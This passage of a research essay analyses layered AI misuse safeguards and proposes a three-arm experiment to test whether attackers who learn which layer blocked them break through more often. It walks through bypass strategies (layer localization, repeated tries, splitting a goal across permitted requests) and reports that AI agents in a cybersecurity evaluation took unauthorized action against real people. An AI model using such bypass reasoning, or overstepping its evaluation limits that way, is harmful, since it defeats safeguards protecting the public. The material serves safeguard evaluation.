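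Overlap also has a drawback, since layers that examine the same material may miss the same attacks. Cunningham and colleagues found some evidence that combining a probe with an external classifier limits this problem. On past jailbreak attempts, the probe's scores agreed less with an external classifier's scores than two external classifiers' scores agreed with each other.

### Repairing the stack

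A developer can also update its defenses so that a known attack stops working. Three days after Fable 5's launch, the US government imposed export controls on it after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way past its safeguards. The researchers had got the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating how to exploit one. Anthropic suspended the model for everyone, trained a new classifier with the government's help, and restored access on July 1, less than three weeks later. Anthropic found that several weaker models could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could reproduce the demonstration.

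The new classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99 percent of cases, but the repair meant an outage for users, followed by more refusals of harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic later reduced these false refusals, and Fable 5.1 blocks significantly less defensive coding work than Fable 5 did.

Blocking a specific technique should work best against people who copied it without understanding why it worked. Against an attacker who does understand, the developer can repair the cause, but must diagnose it first. When government testers found a universal jailbreak in an early version of the classifiers, Anthropic restructured the safeguards to address the whole class of vulnerability instead of patching the one attack.

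Developers can repair defenses quickly only while they control the model. Once a company releases a model's weights (the learned numbers that determine its behavior), users can run their own copies and switch off the classifiers. The AI Security Institute needed about 20 minutes to break one open-weight model, compared with five hours for a well-defended closed one.

A defense that blocks 99 percent of attempts can still be weak against repetition. If each attempt independently has a 1 percent chance of getting through, an attacker has a 63 percent chance of at least one success in 100 tries. Anthropic says that what gets past its repaired classifier isn't detailed enough to help a cyberattacker. In general, though, a repair of this kind needs a separate measure to limit the number of tries.

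### Watching the account

Attack attempts leave records that developers can use. The AI Security Institute mentions safeguards that try to detect and ban malicious users, and Anthropic analyzes past traffic for patterns of misuse.

Suppose each failed attempt carries a chance d of getting the attacker banned, and each attempt succeeds with chance s. The chance of succeeding before a ban is

s/(s + d − sd).

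If three independent layers each let through 5 percent of attempts, a blind attempt has a 1 in 8,000 chance of passing all three. If each attempt also has a 1 percent chance of getting the account banned, a blind attacker has about a 1 percent chance of succeeding before losing the account. An attacker who solves the layers one at a time, and keeps each solution, has a 58 percent chance. With a supply of new accounts, the blind attacker would lose an average of about 80 before succeeding, and the layer-by-layer attacker would lose fewer than one.

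Account monitoring therefore hurts brute force most, but it can stop diagnosis too if it is sensitive enough. If one failure in ten led to a ban, the layer-by-layer attacker's chance of success would fall to about 3 percent.

Reviewing a whole session also helps detect attacks that no single request reveals. Trajectory Labs reported 11 possible breaks of Fable 5.1. Anthropic concluded that one was permitted work and that the other ten used requests its policy allows individually. A classifier that judges each request separately should let these through, but a reviewer with the whole history might recognize their combined purpose.

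Such monitoring requires the developer to keep and examine people's conversations, and it can penalize innocent users. Suppose a system wrongly flags 0.05 percent of harmless requests at random. Someone who sends 3,000 harmless requests a month would get 1.5 flags on average, and a rule that suspended accounts after three flags in a month would catch about 19 percent of such users. Real flags cluster by subject, so biologists and security professionals would be wrongly suspended more often. Human review before a ban would help, but more people would then read private conversations.

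Most published success rates don't account for detection. Among the studies of human players, only the password game study calculated the effect of ending a session after repeated blocks. Organizers of bounty programs want participants to keep trying after a block, and Anthropic counts its automated attacker as successful whenever it completes a task within its limit. A break after 300 blocked requests would count the same as one after three, although outside the test the attacker blocked 300 times would be much more likely to have lost the account.

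## Designing evaluations that include attackers who localize layers

Before testing, evaluators need to decide which claim about real attackers they want to check. In 2025, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published two proposals for doing this.

### From a test result to a claim about risk

In the first, *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, a developer starts by turning a general policy, such as a ban on using its model for cyberattacks, into a requirement for its safeguards. AISI recommends stating which attackers the requirement covers and what the developer assumes about them. The developer then describes its safeguards, gathers evidence that they work, plans regular retests, and explains in writing why it believes all this is enough. AISI wants outsiders to gather or assess some of the evidence.

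Under these principles, a success rate is evidence of whether safeguards meet a stated requirement. Requiring them to stop a novice who knows nothing about them is much weaker than requiring them to stop someone who can tell which layer blocked each attempt. A red team that only cycles through techniques can provide evidence about the first requirement but very little about the second.

AISI's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* describes a way to decide how much resistance is enough. The post summarizes a paper by Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*. A safety case is a structured argument that a system's risk stays below a chosen limit. In this one, a hypothetical developer gives testers a set of harmful requests and, for each tester, plots the number of requests answered so far against the hours spent getting past safeguards.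 The developer then uses an "uplift model" to convert these curves into an estimate of how much harm the AI system would add.

Suppose an attacker with an unprotected model could get Q requests answered per day, so that r requests would take r/Q days. If getting past the safeguards for those requests takes another E(r) days, the model assumes that

p_post(r/Q + E(r)) = p_pre(r/Q),

where p is the attacker's chance of causing the harm after the time in parentheses, with safeguards (post) or without them (pre). In other words, safeguards delay attackers without changing what they eventually achieve. The protection comes from people giving up, so the developer also has to estimate how long would-be attackers would persist.

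For example, suppose a plan needs 100 answers and the attacker can use 10 a day, so it takes 10 days without safeguards. If evading the safeguards adds 40 days, the plan takes 50. If localization cuts the evasion time to 10 days, the plan takes 20. If 5 percent of would-be attackers would persist for 50 days and 30 percent for 20, six times as many would finish with localization. A red team that never localizes would measure 40 days of evasion time, even though an attacker who localizes needs only 10. These numbers are invented, and Clymer and colleagues warn that a real developer's inputs would also be highly uncertain.

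AISI also suggests testing some components separately and combining the results. Alotaibi and Ahmed found that this can make a stack look safer than it is, but the main evaluation in the worked safety case keeps the refusals and classifiers together and separates out only account bans. That is less risky than combining separate results for each classifier, because a ban doesn't change how the other layers judge a prompt.

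### An experiment with three arms

To measure the value of localization, an experiment needs attackers who differ only in what they learn about the blocking layer. A developer could set up a test copy of its stack, choose a fixed set of harmful requests, and randomly assign attackers to three groups, or "arms", as clinical researchers call them:

- In the verdict-only arm, attackers learn whether each attempt succeeded.
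- In the true-layer arm, they also learn which layer blocked a failed attempt.
- In the wrong-layer arm, they receive the name of a layer that did not block it.

Every attacker has the same number of attempts per request, the same time limit and a full record of their own earlier prompts. This separates the effect of the layer verdicts from the effect of having those prompts, which the Gemini experiment did not do. Apart from the label, a block has to produce the same notice after the same delay in every arm. Otherwise, attackers in the verdict-only arm might work out which layer blocked them.

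The wrong-layer arm is a placebo control. Any label might lead an attacker to stop and think, or to abandon a prompt that isn't working, and the true-layer arm would then do better for reasons unrelated to localization.

Convincing wrong labels are hard to produce when one layer makes most of the blocks. If the input classifier makes 70 percent of them, researchers who always give wrong labels can name it at most 30 percent of the time, and an attentive attacker may become suspicious. The researchers could instead draw labels at random in the true proportions, but if the other three layers make 10 percent of the blocks each, those labels would be right 52 percent of the time by chance. The problem disappears if four layers each make a quarter of the blocks, since the researchers can then give a wrong label every time and still name each layer equally often.

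Human testers also need to consent to being misled. The researchers can tell everyone in advance that some testers' labels will be unreliable, without saying whose, and explain afterwards. But this warning will make people in the true-layer arm trust their labels less, which probably shrinks the effect. Automated attackers avoid this problem.

They also make the equal-budget baseline easy to calculate. An attacker makes its first attempt before getting any feedback, so with several fresh runs per request, the researchers can pool first attempts from all three arms and apply the formula Kramár and colleagues used.

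### What each result would mean

| Result | Most likely meaning |
|---|---|
| True layer best, wrong layer worst | Attackers act on the labels, and accurate localization helps |
| True layer best, other two equal | Accurate labels help, and attackers detect or ignore false ones |
| Both labeled arms beat verdict only by the same amount | Receiving any label helps, whether or not it is right |
| True layer equals verdict only, wrong layer worse | Attackers believe the labels but gain nothing from true ones |
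| All three equal | Attackers ignore the labels, or localization doesn't help against this stack |
| Verdict only best | Labels distract attackers |

The fourth result could occur because attackers had already worked out, without help, which layer blocked them. Hiding that information would then protect the developer very little, though misleading refusals might still waste attackers' time.

A three-way tie is the hardest result to interpret. If attackers revised their prompts the same way whatever the label, they weren't using it. If the label changed their revisions but not their success rate, the tie is evidence against the value of localization for that stack. A tie is also expected when one layer does nearly all the blocking, as in the stack around Vicuna, so the developer should measure each layer's strength beforehand.

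Even the first result would show only that knowing which layer blocked an attack helps, since the labels in this experiment don't include the reason for the block. The result would also apply only to attackers similar to those tested, so the experiment would be worth repeating with a second attack program and a second stack.

### How many cases it takes

Suppose attackers in the verdict-only arm succeed on 20 percent of requests, and the researchers want to be able to detect a rise to 35 percent. The standard formula for the number of cases in each arm is

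n = [1.96√(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84√(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₂ − p₁)²,

where p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates and p̄ is their average. The 1.96 sets the risk of a false alarm: if the arms are really equal, a two-sided test will wrongly report a difference 5 percent of the time. The 0.84 gives the experiment 80 percent power, meaning an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of the chosen size. Here the numerator is about 3.10 and the denominator 0.0225, so each arm needs about 138 independent cases, or 414 in all.

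| Success rates to tell apart | Cases per arm |
|---|---|
| 20% and 35% | 138 |
| 20% and 30% | 294 |
| 20% and 25% | 1,094 |
| 1% and 2% | 2,319 |

These figures are for one comparison between two arms, and the researchers should specify that comparison in advance. To test all three pairs of arms, they can divide the 5 percent risk of a false positive among the three tests, which raises the first figure to about 185.

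If one tester attacks all 138 requests, the results aren't independent, because they depend heavily on that person's skill. Suppose each tester handles ten requests, and the correlation between the same person's results is 0.1. The required number of cases then grows by a factor of 1 + 9 × 0.1 = 1.9, to 263 per arm, which takes 27 testers. Public contests attract enough people to fill three arms, but few developers could hire 81 experts. Human experiments will therefore mostly be able to detect large effects, while automated attackers can run enough cases to detect smaller ones.

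Testing the same requests in every arm can reduce the number of cases needed. If the arms get different requests, one might happen to get more easy ones and look better than it is. When the requests are shared, researchers can compare arms request by request, and only requests with different results in the two arms count for or against either. The reduction depends on how consistently a request is easy or hard. Alotaibi and Ahmed found a correlation of 0.62 between repeated attacks on unprotected Vicuna. At that level, about 59 requests would be enough to tell 20 percent from 35 percent. At 0.30, their average for Llama-2, it would take about 101, and with no correlation, pairing would not reduce the number at all.

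Automated attackers can start fresh on each request in all three arms, but people remember what they tried, so a different person should attack the request in each arm. Each person should also stay in one arm throughout, because someone who has learned how the stack works from true labels will carry that knowledge into the next arm.

The table's last row is a problem for anyone testing a strong stack, where successes are rare. The developer could get more successes by loosening the thresholds, but the experiment would then probably understate the value of localization against the real stack, because localization saves the most attempts when layers are strong.

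Researchers should also choose a stopping rule in advance, rather than stop as soon as the difference looks convincing. Checking at five equally spaced points, and stopping at the first result that passes a 5 percent test, raises the risk of a false alarm to about 14 percent. AISI's optstop tool stops an evaluation once its estimates are precise or stable enough, which is a safer reason to stop than a favorable result.

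### What to record and report

A comparison of success rates can be unfair even with a large sample. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, liken many published comparisons to judging a new drug by two-year survival and the old one by three-year survival. They argue that two attack success rates are comparable only if the quantities they estimate are worth comparing and both measurements are valid. A report therefore has to specify the harmful requests, how the testers chose them, what resources and information attackers had, what counted as success, and how many tries each result combines.

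The three-arm design keeps most of this constant, but errors in judging success can still distort the comparison. Suppose a judge recognizes every real success but also passes 10 percent of failures. True success rates of 20 and 35 percent then appear as 28 and 41.5 percent, so the gap shrinks from 15 points to 13.5. If the judge makes this mistake in only one arm, perhaps because attackers there tend to get vague answers that sound harmful, two arms with the same true rate of 20 percent appear to have rates of 20 and 28 percent. Judges shouldn't know which arm a reply came from, and people should check a sample of their decisions in each arm.

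For every attempt, the log should record which layer decided the outcome and what verdict every other input-checking layer would have given on the same prompt, even though the attacker never sees those verdicts. Without them, the developer can't tell whether one layer or three would have blocked a prompt. Some stacks have no single deciding layer. Anthropic's production system, for example, adds a probe's score to a classifier's. In that case, the log should contain both scores, and the true-layer arm should name the combination.

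Effort matters as much as final success, and effort figures have to include testers who never succeeded. Suppose three testers succeed after 2, 4 and 6 hours, and two more reach a 10-hour limit without succeeding. The average for the successful testers is 4 hours, but the median for all five is 6. The password game's published averages left out players who never succeeded.

Medical statisticians use a similar approach to handle data from patients who are still alive at the end of a study, and *Helpful to a Fault* (Talokar, Tarun and colleagues, 2026) applies their methods to red-teaming. It plots a "discovery curve", the share of requests broken by each step in the budget. Adding up the curve's height at every step gives a single score that is higher when attacks succeed earlier. For example, if two arms each break 40 percent of requests within ten steps, one entirely at the first step and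 the other entirely at the tenth, they score 4.0 and 0.4, even though their success rates are equal.

Their other measure is the hazard, the chance that the next step succeeds given that all earlier ones failed. Talokar and colleagues compare hazards within each request, so easy requests aren't compared with hard ones. A hazard ratio of 2 between the true-layer and verdict-only arms would mean that, at any step, a request still unbroken was twice as likely to be broken next in the true-layer arm. These methods can mislead if testers drop out when they feel stuck, because the remaining testers then look too successful. Paying everyone to use the full budget helps prevent this.

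Hours are also hard to measure. To estimate the effort in Anthropic's first classifier test, Sharma and colleagues divided the usage logs into blocks of time, counted the blocks with activity, and chose the block length that best matched the hours reported in a survey. They note that participants may have overstated their hours and that heavy traffic may have come from scripts. An experiment can reduce this uncertainty by logging start and stop times and recording scripted attempts separately from typed ones.

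The report should state how often the assembled stack wrongly refuses requests, using the same thresholds as in the attacks, for both ordinary traffic and harmless requests that resemble harmful ones.

It should also state whether detection would have ended each attack. Actually banning testers would waste their time and make results erratic, so Clymer and colleagues leave the accounts open, tell testers when they would have lost one, and add a time penalty. A separate team works out how long it takes to get around a ban. If replacing an account takes 8 hours, a tester who succeeds after 12 hours and three would-be bans gets a score of 36 hours. Experts have to adjust for methods that would be illegal for testers to try. In the three-arm experiment, recording detection could reveal a benefit of localization that success rates don't show, if attackers in the true-layer arm succeed as often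 as the others but make fewer suspicious requests.

### Choosing and training the testers

Clymer and colleagues recommend a mix of contractors, hired for proven skill at getting past safeguards, and members of the public working for bounties. Contractors would receive a wage plus a bonus for results. Testers should be at least as capable and well equipped as the attackers they represent, with access to the internet, other AI models and a cash budget. They should have no stake in the product's release, such as shares in the company.

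They suggest keeping contractors motivated by dropping those who perform much worse than the rest. That would suit the three-arm experiment badly, because it would remove failures from the data and might remove slow, careful diagnosers before they succeeded. A fixed wage for the whole period, with a smaller bonus for success, would be better. Budgets also need to leave attackers time to think. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), US government testers first judged two flaws in its ChatGPT Agent useless to attackers, and only later found a way to combine them with another weakness in an attack that worked about half the time.

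In a safety case, testers may attack requests in any order and look for the easiest, which gives a cautious estimate of risk. In the three-arm experiment, however, the researchers should assign the requests, because attackers who chose their own might end up with different requests in each arm.

Researchers should record testers' experience and randomize veterans and newcomers separately, so that each arm gets a similar mix. Including both groups also guards against the fixation that misled experienced electronics workers. Everyone, including the verdict-only arm, should receive the same training, modeled on the navy course, or researchers won't be able to separate the effect of labels from the effect of training. A developer with enough testers could randomize training as well, since a label may be useless to someone who doesn't know what the layer does.

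Grading can also reveal information to testers. Clymer and colleagues' main design lets testers submit answers repeatedly and see a correctness score each time, with a limit such as one submission every five minutes. They also consider a more realistic version, in which wrong submissions carry a heavy penalty, and a more cautious one, in which testers know the right answer beforehand. Any of these could work in the experiment if all three arms use the same one.

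### Is layer-level feedback realistic?

Ordinary users rarely get such feedback, but some government testers get far more. OpenAI let AISI read the reasoning of its internal safety monitors, switch off selected safeguards to test the rest, and work without the risk of a ban. OpenAI says real attackers would not have these advantages, which exposed failures that malicious users would be much less likely to encounter. AISI's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* confirms that its tests benefited from non-public tools and details of the safeguards. The government testers who worked with Anthropic could develop an attack on an unprotected model and then adapt it to stronger defenses.

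The true-layer arm is therefore deliberately conservative for most systems. It is more realistic for products that tell users when a classifier has acted, as Fable mostly does, and could become realistic for any system whose internal details leaked. The verdict-only arm represents the ordinary outsider, and the gap between the two arms measures how much the stack's protection depends on attackers not knowing which layer stopped them.

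If the rates are 20 and 35 percent, a developer should plan for 35 percent unless it has reason to believe attackers will stay ignorant for as long as the system is in use. If both rates are near 20 percent, the choice between them hardly matters. Reporting both also partly answers Clymer and colleagues' concern that overly cautious evaluations risk "crying wolf" and burdening companies unnecessarily.

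Layer-level feedback makes the test conservative only about what attackers know. A tester who is always told which layer blocked an attempt, but has only one afternoon, may still be a weaker opponent than an outsider who has six months without that feedback, or a large group of outsiders who share what they find.

### Handling dangerous results

The obvious objection to such an experiment is that it would produce working attacks, each with a record of the layers it passed. Anyone who stole this data would have both the attacks and a guide to the weak points. Even publishing the results in good faith could teach attackers which layer to concentrate on.

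Researchers can reduce the danger before the test begins. Clymer and colleagues mention using proxy questions in place of harmful ones. A developer could also train a test copy of its classifiers to block a harmless subject, such as beekeeping, so that a successful attack produces only harmless information. But an attack that defeats the beekeeping classifier may also work on the real one, so the developer would still need to protect the prompts.

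The people who analyze the experiment need only the arm, the request number, the attempt number, a code for the deciding layer and the outcome. A small team can store those prompts separately and give the developer whatever it needs for repairs.

Automated attackers also need to be contained. In 2026 AISI disclosed that AI agents in a routine cybersecurity evaluation had taken sustained, unauthorized action against real people and organizations. It has since changed how it secures its evaluations and says more work remains. A program rewarded for finding ways around barriers should run on an isolated copy of the stack, with no route to the open internet.

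Publication can then happen in stages. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, propose confidentiality agreements that cover full prompts and harmful outputs but let researchers describe their work in general terms once the developer has fixed the problem or a set period has passed. They also want exceptions that let researchers inform governments and other developers with the same weakness. In the three-arm experiment, researchers would report attacks to the affected developers at once and publish the success rates, budgets and false refusals after the embargo. The rates for named layers could wait until the developer had repaired those layers, and the prompts might never become public.

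Existing channels for reporting vulnerabilities are poorly suited to this. *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) found that, of 264 companies, 36 percent had no such channel and only 18 percent explicitly mentioned AI-related risks. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that, among the leading developers, only OpenAI and Anthropic offered a concrete way to report jailbreaks. Both companies' programs for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks barred participants from disclosing findings without permission, though Anthropic's separate program for cyberattack jailbreaks was more open. Gleave runs FAR.AI, a nonprofit that tests models for developers, so he has both experience with such programs and a stake in how they work.

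They would eventually like an independent clearinghouse to receive reports, grade their severity and coordinate repairs. A new channel would also need staff. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats* reports that AISI and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre warn that sorting and managing reports can take substantial work. The two agencies recommend that developers define a program's scope clearly, fix known weaknesses before launch, and make reports easy to track and reproduce.

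These precautions would not remove the risk, but the experiment would add less risk than the objection implies, because OpenAI and Anthropic already give selected testers layer-level information and collect the attacks those testers find. Randomizing who receives the information would require few extra attacks and would show whether the information makes a difference.

Secrecy also creates a risk that a developer that controls publication will release a reassuring result and withhold an embarrassing one, citing safety in both cases. Before testing starts, the researchers could deposit the design, the main comparison and the planned publication date with a government institute or another outside body. If the developer later withheld the results, that body would at least know that the experiment had taken place.
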